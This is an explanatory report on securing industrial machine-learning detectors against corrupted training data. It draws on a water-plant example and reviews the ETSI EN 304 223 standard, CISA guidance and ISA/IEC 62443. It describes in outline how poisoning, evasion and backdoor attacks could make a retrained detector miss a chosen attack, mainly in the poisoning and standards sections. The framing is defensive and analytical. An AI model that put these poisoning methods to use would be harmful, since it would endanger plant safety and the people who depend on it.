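# Standards, threat sharing and poisoning tests for the security of industrial AI

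## Industrial AI and the ways its training data can be corrupted

Industrial AI means machine-learning models that monitor, predict or help control a physical process. A water company may use one to warn that a pump is wearing out, and a grid company may use one to forecast changes in its network's frequency. These models work alongside a site's operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, and they learn from records of that equipment. Someone who can alter the records can corrupt what a model learns, and the model may then fail to detect the event its owner bought it to detect.

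Attacks on OT are no longer rare. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026 (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, 2026). They attacked programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small, rugged computers that each do a narrow job, such as opening a valve at a set water level or dosing chlorine. The attackers changed passwords to lock staff out and changed network addresses to cut the controllers off, according to a CISA notice quoted in AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026). Corrupted training data is harder for staff to notice than an attack of this kind, because the pumps keep running and the damage may show only when a later attack fails to trigger an alarm. The July accounts describe tampering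 with controllers rather than models, but controllers like these supply the models' training data.

### What the models do at each level of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the machinery up to the company's office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries, includes a table that matches uses of AI to each level.

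| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors; actuators such as pumps and valves | Source of the data that models train on |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, operator screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
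| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, historians | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

A historian is a database that stores a plant's past sensor readings and control signals. CISA notes that levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, while large language models belong to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from lower levels. So corrupted training data on the plant floor usually means wrong numbers in a table rather than wrong text. Because data flows upward, one false reading at level 0 can reach every model above it.

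### A water plant that retrains its detector every month

In a hypothetical example, the organisation that runs a town's water-treatment plant (the operator) has bought an anomaly detector from a vendor. The detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the plant departs from it. The plant's historian stores every signal once a minute, so thirty days yield 43,200 rows, and one per cent of them covers a little over seven hours. On the first of each month, the operator retrains the detector from scratch on the previous thirty days, after removing any minutes that set off an alarm or that staff logged as an incident.

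The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, set out the usual arithmetic. At each moment the detector compares every signal with its own reconstruction and keeps the largest gap, called the residual *r*. It raises an alarm if the smallest residual in a short window exceeds a threshold *τ*:

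min(*r* over the window) > *τ*

With *τ* at 0.2, five residuals of 0.3, 0.4, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.5 cause no alarm, because one falls below the threshold. The rule prevents staff from being called out for every brief spike. It also means that an attacker can avoid an alarm without a perfect reconstruction, as long as the residuals fall below *τ* often enough.

A reading, such as the flow from a pump, can be corrupted at the meter before it reaches the training set. The meter may have slipped out of calibration, or an attacker may have tampered with it or its connection. Kravchik and colleagues assume the attacker acts at this point, because sensors are scattered over a wide area while the controller is often in a guarded building. They argue that a second meter protects against breakdowns but not against a targeted attack, since both meters share a location, the same protection and, often, a supply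 chain.

The PLC reads the meter, adjusts the pump and sends the value on, but an intruder in the PLC can send a different value. The reading then goes to the SCADA system and appears on the operator's screen. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a CISA advisory describing attackers who manipulated the displayed data at this stage and disabled alarm logic, so that unsafe conditions arose without staff being alerted. Finally, the historian stores the reading, where anyone with permission to write to the database can alter it days later.

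A reading is classed as normal or not normal only when an engineer exports the month's tables to a workstation, merges them and removes the incidents. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists missing labels, event windows that do not line up with the data, and unsafe merging of exports as ways this step can fail. Suppose an attack ran from 02:00 to 03:00, and the incident log keeps summer time while the historian does not. The engineer deletes the wrong hour, and the hour of attack enters the training set as normal operation. A script then rescales the signals and drops unreadable rows. A bug in the script, or an intruder with access to it, can change a whole column at once.

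Where the data is corrupted affects who might notice. A false value at the meter or the PLC also affects how the pump runs, so the plant may show physical symptoms. Corruption from the historian onward need not alter the running process, as Ozbek and colleagues point out, so a shift supervisor could watch the screens all month and see nothing wrong.

### Poisoning, evasion, backdoors, contamination and drift

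The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the reference vocabulary for attacks on models in its taxonomy AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data inserts or modifies records so that the resulting model misbehaves. At the water plant, an intruder might alter stored flow readings so that the detector trained on them next month treats an abnormally low flow as routine.

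In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and shapes the live input to a deployed model so that the model misjudges it. In the plant, the attacker would have to send readings that keep the residual under the threshold during the attack. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors struggled to cause serious physical effects while evading the detector. Such an attacker has a reason to poison the detector first.

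A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a form of poisoning and note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the later input, to present the trigger. The plant's detector might stop raising alarms whenever two valve signals follow a particular pattern, yet pass every acceptance test because ordinary tests do not contain that pattern.

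Official documents differ on whether accidental corruption counts as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues place failures without an adversary outside their scope, whereas CISA writes of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". The hour of attack data that entered through a clock error is therefore poisoning under CISA's wording but outside the scope of the other document. It is clearer to keep "poisoning" for deliberate corruption and to call bad training records of either origin "contamination". The training algorithm treats both kinds of records alike, but the difference matters to the operator, who would correct the clock after an accident like this one and search for an intruder after an attack.

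Model drift occurs when the plant changes but the model stays the same, and it involves no bad records. CISA describes drift as a loss of accuracy over time when a model receives data that its original training did not represent, and adds that changes to the production process can affect performance. A new pump or an unusually dry summer would cause drift because the readings, though accurate, would no longer match what the detector learned as normal.

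The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, which also gives an attacker a way to poison the model. In the scenario that Kravchik and colleagues study, only data that raised no alarm enters the next round of training, so the attacker has to shift the readings gradually, and each retrained model accepts a slightly larger deviation than the last. In their example, a tank ends up reporting a low level when it is full, and overflows. Slow poisoning and ordinary drift can look much the same in the historian, because both can appear as a signal that wanders over some weeks.

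Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of industrial detectors that retrain on operating data as availability poisoning, which degrades a model across the board. They say that operators can usually detect availability poisoning by watching standard performance measures, but this applies poorly to industrial detectors. The poisoning attack that Kravchik and colleagues designed has to let one chosen attack through without raising false alarms on normal data. That is closer to what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which they describe as notoriously hard to defend against. An operator who watched only the number of false alarms would see no sign of the poisoning.

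### Why a plant differs from an office

Poisoning an AI system at an industrial plant can have physical consequences. Mondaq writes that the FBI reported loss of pressure and flooding from the July 2026 attacks, and warned that low pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) ranks human safety first and protection of the process second, and calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. This also limits how an operator can respond to suspected poisoning. Lowering the detector's threshold would make it more sensitive, but false alarms distract staff and can cause needless shutdowns.

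NIST gives operational technology (OT) a life of 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office IT. Many OT systems lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and may not have the computing power to add them. Some run operating systems that their makers no longer support, and operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. For training data, the missing logs are probably the worst problem. If a controller keeps no record of who changed what, an engineer who doubts a reading has little to check it against.

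The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with small staffs, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026). Few utilities that small can spare someone to inspect 43,200 rows a month.

Most plants have few or no recorded attacks, whereas a mail provider sees labelled spam every day. Plant detectors therefore commonly train on normal data only. Ozbek and colleagues explain that this makes contamination especially damaging, because the detector never learns a boundary between normal and attack. It learns only what normal data looks like, and bad records distort that. Without recorded attacks, the operator also cannot measure the false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that the detector misses, which a poisoner aims to raise.

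The operator also can't simply stop retraining. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two public datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The process had drifted so far that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer. Clean data from another site is little help because each control system is tailored to its own process, so the operator has to train on the plant's own records, even though someone may have tampered with them.

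### Standards, guidance, laws and benchmarks

An operator who asks how to protect such a detector will find four kinds of document and can easily mistake the authority of one for that of another.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | A standards body | Nobody, until a contract or a law calls for it | That an organisation took the listed steps, if someone has checked |
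| Agency guidance | A government agency | Nobody | Nothing about a particular plant; it sets out advice |
| Law | A legislature, often with detailed rules from a regulator | Everyone within its scope | That a duty exists, and in a case of enforcement whether someone broke it |
| Benchmark | Researchers, usually | Nobody | How certain models scored on certain data against certain attacks |

Official guidance can sound binding when it is not. CISA and its partners state at the end of their document that it imposes no requirements and that all action under it is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues include a similar note and add that their report provides no legal defence. Legal duties come from other sources. For American water utilities, Mondaq points to the reporting obligations in the Safe Drinking Water Act, which apply regardless of any guidance.

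Conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether a product or organisation meets a standard, gives the standard more weight. Even then, the assessor normally confirms only that the operator has a process, such as controlling who can edit the historian. It takes an experiment to find out whether the detector would still catch an attack after someone got past those controls.

A benchmark, a fixed dataset with a fixed way of scoring, supports conclusions only about the conditions it covers. For example, one test by Ozbek and colleagues adds random noise of a single fixed strength to stored readings. They write that a near-zero effect would establish limited sensitivity to that configuration, not general robustness.

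For now, operators will find few AI standards written for industrial plants. CISA observes that current international technical standards for AI broadly fit deployment in IT environments. For OT, it recommends that operators evaluate those from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

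## ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard for AI security

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a 16-page standard for protecting AI systems against attack, including data poisoning. ETSI wrote it for AI systems in general, so a water company has to work out what each provision means for a detector that learns from pump and valve data. The standard is voluntary and free to download.

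### From a British code to a European standard

The standard goes back to a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, on which the UK government consulted in 2024. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, traces the standard to that code and to earlier guidelines by CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In April 2025 ETSI published its own version as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Cadzow (2025), who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, described that specification as based on the British consultation. The European standard still refers to "the voluntary Code" when defining end-users, although its list of references includes no such code.

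An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification on its own, but a European Standard also needs the support of national standards bodies. These bodies had from 8 September to 8 December 2025 to comment and vote on EN 304 223, and ETSI adopted it on the last day.

The wording barely changed between the April specification and the standard. The two are easy to compare because ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the specification provision by provision. The editors removed a few loose phrases. For example, the specification advised monitoring a model's internal states where developers and operators "feel" it could help, and the standard omits that word. The provisions on threat modelling, data sanitisation, provenance and log analysis did not change in substance.

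The same guide gives examples of how to meet each provision in four settings: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a large language model sold through an interface, and a small organisation's openly available model. None of them is industrial, but the fraud detector is most like the water plant because it too looks for rare bad events in a stream of records and may learn from recent data.

### Phases, principles and roles

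ETSI arranges thirteen principles in five phases of an AI system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
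| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, the same total that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave for the April specification. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an organisation that claims to conform must meet every "shall" that applies to it but may depart from a "should". At least one "shall" appears in 49 of the provisions, and the other 23 contain only "should".

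Most of the duties fall on developers, system operators and data custodians. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator builds the system into its own infrastructure or maintains it there. A data custodian controls who may use the data and is responsible for its integrity. The system operator need not be the organisation that runs the plant, though at the water works the same company fills both roles.

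The vendor that built the detector is a developer, and the team in charge of the historian is a data custodian. The water company is probably also a developer, with a developer's duties to document and test. Each month it produces a new model from its own records, which appears to count as creating or adapting one. ETSI allows one organisation to hold several roles. A company that only presses a button in the vendor's software might dispute that it is a developer, so the contract should state who is responsible.

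The shift staff who watch for alarms are end-users, so provision 5.2.3-4 requires the company to tell them before it updates the model. ETSI suggests at least a month's notice and a month-long preview in its guide. To follow this advice, a company that updates its detector on the first of every month would have to announce each model before the previous one went into use.

### What the provisions on poisoning require

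ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into training datasets. The hour of attack data that entered the water plant's records through a clock error would not count as poisoning if nobody put it there on purpose. The duty to sanitise data still covers it, because ETSI defines sanitisation as removing errors and inconsistencies as well as malicious content.

The table lists the provisions that matter most for a detector trained on plant data.

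| Provision | Who acts | What they do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers, system operators | Analyse threats and manage risks | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers, system operators | Include poisoning in the threat model and review it regularly | Should |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, data custodians, system operators | Check and sanitise data, and repeat this at certain model revisions | Shall |
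| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Document where public training data came from and how they use it | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Record at least the source and the date and time of collection | Should |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Test models for security before release | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operators | Test before deployment, with developers' support | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Developers, system operators | Use independent security testers | Should |
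| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Share test findings with system operators | Should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Test again after a major update, as for a new model | Should |
| 5.4.2-1 | System operators | Log system and user actions | Shall |
| 5.4.2-2 | System operators | Analyse the logs for drift, poisoning and other anomalies | Should |

Provision 5.1.3-1 on threat modelling requires a water company to analyse threats, but mentions poisoning only in a recommendation, worded with "should". A company that considered stolen passwords but never corrupted sensor records could still claim to meet the requirement. A useful threat model for the plant would trace a reading from the meter through the controller and the historian to the engineer's workstation, and identify who could change it at each step. It would also cover the retraining of the AI model.

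Provision 5.1.3-2 requires a vendor to tell the system operator about any threat it identifies but cannot resolve. A vendor that knows its detector can learn from poisoned records, and cannot prevent this, would have to tell the water company. The company can then decide how much to spend on the risk, because provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets system operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk.

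**Checks and sanitisation.** Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is the strongest of the group because all of it is a requirement. The parties have to repeat the checks when they revise a model "in response to user feedback or continuous learning". ETSI does not define continuous learning. In the narrow sense, it means a model that keeps adjusting as data arrives, whereas the water plant discards its old detector and trains a new one. But the danger is the same in both cases because new process records change what the model accepts, so the sensible reading is that the company has to repeat the checks every month.

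It is less clear how thorough those checks must be. The water company already filters out alarms and logged incidents, and an assessor could reasonably accept that as sanitisation. But this kind of filter does not catch the gradual poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied, so the company could meet the provision each month while its detector got steadily worse. For the fraud detector, ETSI advises removing incorrect or malicious entries but gives no method for finding them.

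**Testing.** Both the vendor and the water company have to test before the detector goes live, but ETSI leaves the content of the tests to them. The guide doesn't specify tests for a detector of this kind either, and its testing examples for the fraud detector include evasion but not poisoning. A vendor that followed those examples would learn whether an attacker could evade the finished model, but not what happens if the attacker reaches the training data first. Testing for poisoning would mean corrupting part of a clean month of records, retraining, and checking whether the new detector still catches an attack that the old one caught.

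The timing of tests is another weakness. The water plant's detector might be sound at its acceptance test and become poisoned in its fifth month. ETSI recommends new security tests only after major updates, and few people would call thirty more days of the same signals a major update. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, but it is one of the supply-chain rules and seems to concern models that come from someone else. An operator who wants protection would have to apply it voluntarily to each month's model.

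A system operator has to keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so a company could conform without ever reading its logs. A small utility might realistically do this. In its guide, ETSI suggests an alert when the fraud detector flags unusually many transactions in a short time. At the water plant, fewer alarms than expected could be more worrying. ETSI also proposes statistical tests for shifts in the incoming data. These would probably detect slow poisoning, but they would also detect ordinary drift, and an engineer would still have to find out which it was.

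**Recovery.** ETSI requires disaster recovery plans that account for attacks on AI systems, and recommends that system operators be able to restore a known good state. The guide advises backing up the fraud detector's latest clean dataset and model. Slow poisoning makes it hard to tell which version is the latest clean one. If an attacker began in March and staff noticed in August, the July backup would be poisoned, and a company that kept only one previous model would have no clean one to restore. Keeping every monthly model and its training set for a year or more would cost little, because a month of sensor readings takes up little space.

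### Private data and the provenance rule

The provenance rule, 5.2.4-2, covers only public data. ETSI's reason is that someone might have poisoned a public source, and developers are likely to discover this after training, if at all. A record of web addresses and collection times lets them check whether a reported attack reached their dataset. The water plant's training data comes entirely from its own historian, so the standard's most specific rule on provenance does not apply to it.

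Other provisions partly address the same issue, and several of them are requirements. Developers have to keep an audit trail that includes the management of datasets (5.1.2-3). All three parties have to track, authenticate, version and secure their assets (5.2.1-2), and protect training data from unauthorised access (5.2.1-4). Provision 5.2.4-1.1 recommends documenting the sources of all training data, private as well as public. If the company later learned that an intruder had controlled one PLC from 3 to 19 May, a good audit trail would show which models had trained on that controller's readings, much as the provenance rule does for public data.

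The guide adds practical measures that would suit a data historian. For the fraud detector, ETSI proposes role-based access to training data, version control and alerts when someone changes data outside the normal process. For openly available models, it suggests hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. The water company could compute a hash of each day's rows at midnight and keep it on a separate machine that accepts no edits. If an intruder later rewrote Tuesday's flow readings, they would no longer match Tuesday's hash. The hash would not reveal a tampered meter, because the false readings would already be in the rows at midnight.

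So the gap is narrower than the wording of the provenance rule suggests. An operator who applied the general rules carefully would know who had handled the stored records and which model had been trained on them. But the rules don't cover whether a reading was true when it entered the historian, and no provision requires comparing it with an independent source, such as a laboratory sample or a hand-held gauge.

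Provision 5.2.2-3 fits industrial data badly. It allows private training data only in the training and development environments. This makes sense for bank records, which a developer should not leave in a live system, but a water plant's training data is its live record, which staff need in the historian to run the plant. Read literally, the provision would put almost every plant in breach. An assessor would presumably apply it to the exported copy on the engineer's workstation, but ETSI does not specify this.

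### "Withstand" without a number

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. The standard gives no measure for judging whether a system withstands them.

One per cent of the water plant's monthly data is 432 rows. Suppose one vendor's detector still catches nearly every attack after an intruder has corrupted that many rows, while another's misses half. Both vendors can write in their documentation that they designed for adversarial attacks, and no provision in the standard helps the water company distinguish the two detectors. A measurable rule would have to specify at least the share of training rows that the attacker controls, the kind of corruption, the set of attacks that the retrained detector must recognise and the highest acceptable false-negative rate. Researchers already know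 how to run such a test, since they measure how well detectors resist corrupted water-treatment data in roughly this way.

Provision 5.1.3-4 includes a reminder that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after the parties have applied controls, without specifying how much higher.

### How an assessor would check conformity

The guide does not help assessors verify conformity, which ETSI places outside its scope. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to cover this, and ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. In January 2026 techUK reported that TS 104 216 was still in development, and its status since then is unclear. Until it is published, two assessors could use different tests for "withstand" at the same plant and reach opposite conclusions.

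ETSI developed its earlier standard for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, in the same way. A British code of practice (2018) became a technical specification (2019) and then a European Standard, EN 303 645 (2020). In 2021 ETSI added TS 103 701, which sets out how to test a device against that standard. The manufacturer declares which provisions the device meets and describes how. The tester judges whether the described design would satisfy each provision, then checks whether the device matches the description. For the rule against shared default passwords, for example, the tester can read how the factory generates passwords and then look at actual devices.

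If TS 104 216 works the same way, it will suit some of the AI provisions well. A tester could read the water company's procedure for controlling access to the historian, then try to edit a row with an account that should not have permission. For resistance to poisoning, the same approach would mostly confirm that the company does what it wrote down, so a weak filter might well pass if the company described it accurately and ran it every month as described.

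A separate ETSI committee has published a method that fits the monthly retraining better. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), TS 104 008, replaces occasional audits with automatic checks. The method can take its requirements from any standard, law or company policy, not only EN 304 223. When launching it, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that retrain on new data. The water plant, for example, uses twelve different detectors a year, and an annual audit would examine only one of them.

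The process starts with a list of the requirements that apply. The organisation then turns each requirement into something a machine can measure and sets a threshold for it. Software collects the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The next round of measurements shows whether a correction worked. In an ordinary audit, by contrast, people gather evidence through interviews, observation and documents during a fixed period and use their judgement to reach findings.

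At the water plant, a script could run after each retraining, replay twenty simulated attacks against the new detector and block it if it missed more than two. The company would have to store the simulated attacks where a plant intruder could not reach them, or he could tune his poisoning to pass the check. The script would catch many poisoned models that an annual audit would never examine, but not one that had learned to ignore an attack outside the twenty.

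The limit of two missed attacks in that example is arbitrary. TS 104 008 provides a process for testing resistance to poisoning numerically, but ETSI acknowledges that the hard part is turning high-level and often abstract requirements into measurable ones. It leaves that step, including the choice of limits, to each organisation's own planning. A company could therefore set a lenient limit and remain in continuous conformity with it.

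### Who has adopted it

National standards bodies have begun adopting the standard. Estonia's edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is valid from 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) came out on 6 January 2026. ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for all national bodies to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Such adoption is routine for every European Standard. It adds the text to a national catalogue but does not show that any plant in the country follows it.

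The standard also creates no legal duty. EVS lists no directive or regulation linked to it, and it is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with an EU law.

There is little evidence that companies are using the standard. techUK wrote that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted to promote it across industry, and that the government would soon bring its own code into line with it. Intertek's *ETSI establish a baseline cybersecurity standard for AI* uses the April specification to advertise the testing company's AI security services, so at least one firm expects customers to ask for them. No certificate against EN 304 223 appears to be public, for an industrial detector or anything else, which is unsurprising because the assessment document was still unfinished in January.

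The standard is more likely to reach a water works through purchasing. Under provision 5.1.2-7, a system operator that works with an external provider has to carry out due diligence and should make sure the provider follows the standard. ETSI suggests asking providers for evidence. A utility with three office staff cannot assess a neural network, but it can cite the standard's number in a tender and ask bidders how they check training data before retraining.

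### Would numbers make it better?

The main argument for leaving out numerical limits is that the same 72 provisions have to cover a chatbot, a fraud detector and a water plant. A maximum false-negative rate on simulated pump attacks would be relevant only to the water plant. Even among industrial detectors, one for a plant that records data every minute would need a different limit from one for a grid that records many times a second.

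Numeric pass marks also go out of date. An attack that makes a test tough this year may be trivial in three years, whereas "check the data again before retraining" will probably still be good advice. Standards change slowly, and this one was already slightly out of date when ETSI adopted it. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although NIST had published a new edition in March 2025. Readers can work around an old reference, but an outdated pass mark would do more harm because vendors would keep designing their products to meet it. Attackers can also learn from a fixed test which methods every conforming product can already resist.

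However, a standard without numbers gives a water company little help in judging what matters most to it, whether the detector will still work after someone has tampered with its data. The standard rewards good paperwork, because a vendor that wrote a persuasive threat analysis can make the same claim as one that spent a year hardening its model, and will usually charge less. Managers may also take conformity as proof that the detector resists tampering and stop asking whether it does.

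The objection is strong for industrial detectors, but the numbers need not go in EN 304 223 itself. ETSI (2026) announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard's principles to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary. A similar document for industrial control, which the announcement does not mention, could specify how many corrupted rows a detector must tolerate and which attacks it must still catch. ETSI could then revise those requirements every year or two without reopening the standard.

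## Agency guidance and control catalogues for AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published guidance that, unlike EN 304 223, deals only with AI in industrial plants. BP, several security vendors and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the 25-page document. Operators already use two much larger sets of rules: ISA/IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Neither was originally about AI, and the bodies behind them are still working out how they apply to it.

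### What the nine agencies advise

CISA groups its advice under four principles: understand AI, consider how to use it in OT, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. Under the first, operators train staff to interpret a model's output and to keep the manual skills they would need if the model failed. CISA suggests checking the output against other sensors or human senses. At the water plant, a technician could take a weekly reading with a portable flow meter and compare it with the value in the historian. CISA intends such checks to test the model, but this comparison would also expose a false value in the training data.

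The second principle starts with whether the plant needs AI at all. CISA works through a fictional case in which a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The company has to protect the combined data and log every access or change to it. The only risk in the example is replacing equipment too early. A poisoned model could instead let a failing generator keep running, but none of the success measures would test for that directly.

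CISA advises operators to find out where they and their vendors keep OT training data, hold it under their own control, and manage who can view or modify it, including vendors with remote, cloud or offshore access. CISA also warns that a model may retain traces of readings that the plant would otherwise soon discard, so a stolen detector could reveal how the plant runs. Permission to modify data matters most for poisoning, so the water company could begin by listing every account that can write to the historian, including any that the vendor uses for maintenance.

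CISA wants operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products. Operators should ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components, and ask where the vendor hosts its models. They should also be able to switch AI features off. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice. If the water plant's vendor discovered at another site that its detector had learned to ignore low flows, a disclosure clause would require it to tell the plant. The guidance is not binding, so without that clause the vendor could stay silent.

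CISA also prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent access to the plant. It recommends one-way transfers and audited staging areas for data that crosses into business networks. The historian could send each day's rows to a server outside the OT network, where the engineer could train the detector. An intruder who took over that server could not use it to reach the pumps, but he could still alter the copied rows. The historian would also send any false rows it already held. If the detector runs inside the OT network, the company also has to bring each new model back in, and that transfer needs its own checks.

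Under the third principle, CISA recommends testing a model first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and only then in production. Under the fourth, operators should know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. At a plant attacked once in five years, a detector that raises ten false alarms a month would produce 600 false alarms for each real attack. CISA sets no acceptable rate for either kind of error.

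CISA recommends limiting how far AI can actively control OT without human involvement, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also writes that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Operators need a way to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, and should set performance and safety thresholds below which they stop using the AI.

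The water plant's detector only raises alarms, so falling back would mean relying on simpler alarms, such as a fixed limit on the tank level. Deciding when to fall back is harder. A threshold based on missed attacks in a monthly simulation might trigger the fallback after the poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues designed, but one based on false alarms would not, because the poisoning causes none.

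### Two mentions of poisoning

The word "poisoning" occurs only twice in the guidance. CISA first lists it, with access abuse and dependence on synthetic data, among the things to protect OT datasets from, and later gives it as an example of an attack to add to a threat model. CISA does not explain in either place how an operator would recognise poisoned readings, how many a detector could tolerate, or what to do with a model already trained on them.

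The second mention is in a passage that also advises operators to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data". This is sound advice against drift, but it also gives a patient attacker a chance to poison the model through the new data. CISA recommends validating models in simulated environments before deployment. A good simulation could include an attack that a poisoned detector would miss, but the guidance doesn't suggest this.

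The brevity is partly deliberate, because CISA refers readers to *AI Data Security*, a separate joint guide from May 2025, for more on protecting the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. Much of the general advice also makes poisoning harder, especially the controls on who can modify data and the logging of changes. Following all of this advice would make a small utility considerably safer.

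### Zones, conduits and security levels

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop the ISA/IEC 62443 series, which has separate parts for operators, for firms that install and maintain control systems, and for product makers.

An operator who follows it divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and links them through controlled connections called conduits. The water company might put the pumps and PLCs in one zone, the SCADA system and historian in another, and the office computers in a third. The conduit from the PLCs to the historian would carry sensor readings and little else. The office would have no direct route to the PLCs. Zones often follow the Purdue levels, but they don't have to.

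The operator then assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level based on the kind of attacker the zone should withstand.

| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
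| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, the same knowledge and high motivation |

Higher levels bring stricter technical requirements for user authentication, account permissions, system integrity and data flows. After installing the controls, the operator compares the level achieved with the target.

No published part of the ISA/IEC 62443 series appears to deal specifically with AI. ISA (2025) gave the series a key role in making industrial AI secure and reliable, but did so in a position paper that is not part of the standard. The closest recent addition, PAS 62443-1-6 from IEC (2025), covers the industrial internet of things (plant devices that connect to wider networks). It points operators to existing requirements that may help them. IEC says the drafting committee is revising parts of the series to recognise emerging technologies, and names connected devices as its example.

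An operator can still apply the series to AI through the risk assessment in part 3-2, which ISA describes as the first phase of the security lifecycle. The water company can list "someone corrupts the detector's training data" as a threat to the historian's zone, but it has to think of that threat itself. The target level it chooses also depends on how it pictures the attacker. Someone who can shift readings slowly enough to retrain a detector without setting off alarms knows the process well, which fits level 3 better than level 2. A company that chose level 2 with vandals in mind would have set its target too low for this attacker.

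### Does a plant that follows 62443 have little to fear?

In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Labs quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, who believes that a plant following ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that the standard's zones and conduits permit only communication that the operator has explicitly allowed, so the network blocks the AI in a new controller from communicating outside its zone by default.

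This is convincing for several risks. The controller could not send the plant's readings to a vendor's cloud, and an intruder in the office network would struggle to reach the historian. Labs also cites a 2025 IBM survey in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches happened in business systems rather than plants, but they support Reynolds's point that familiar security failures explain many of AI's security problems.

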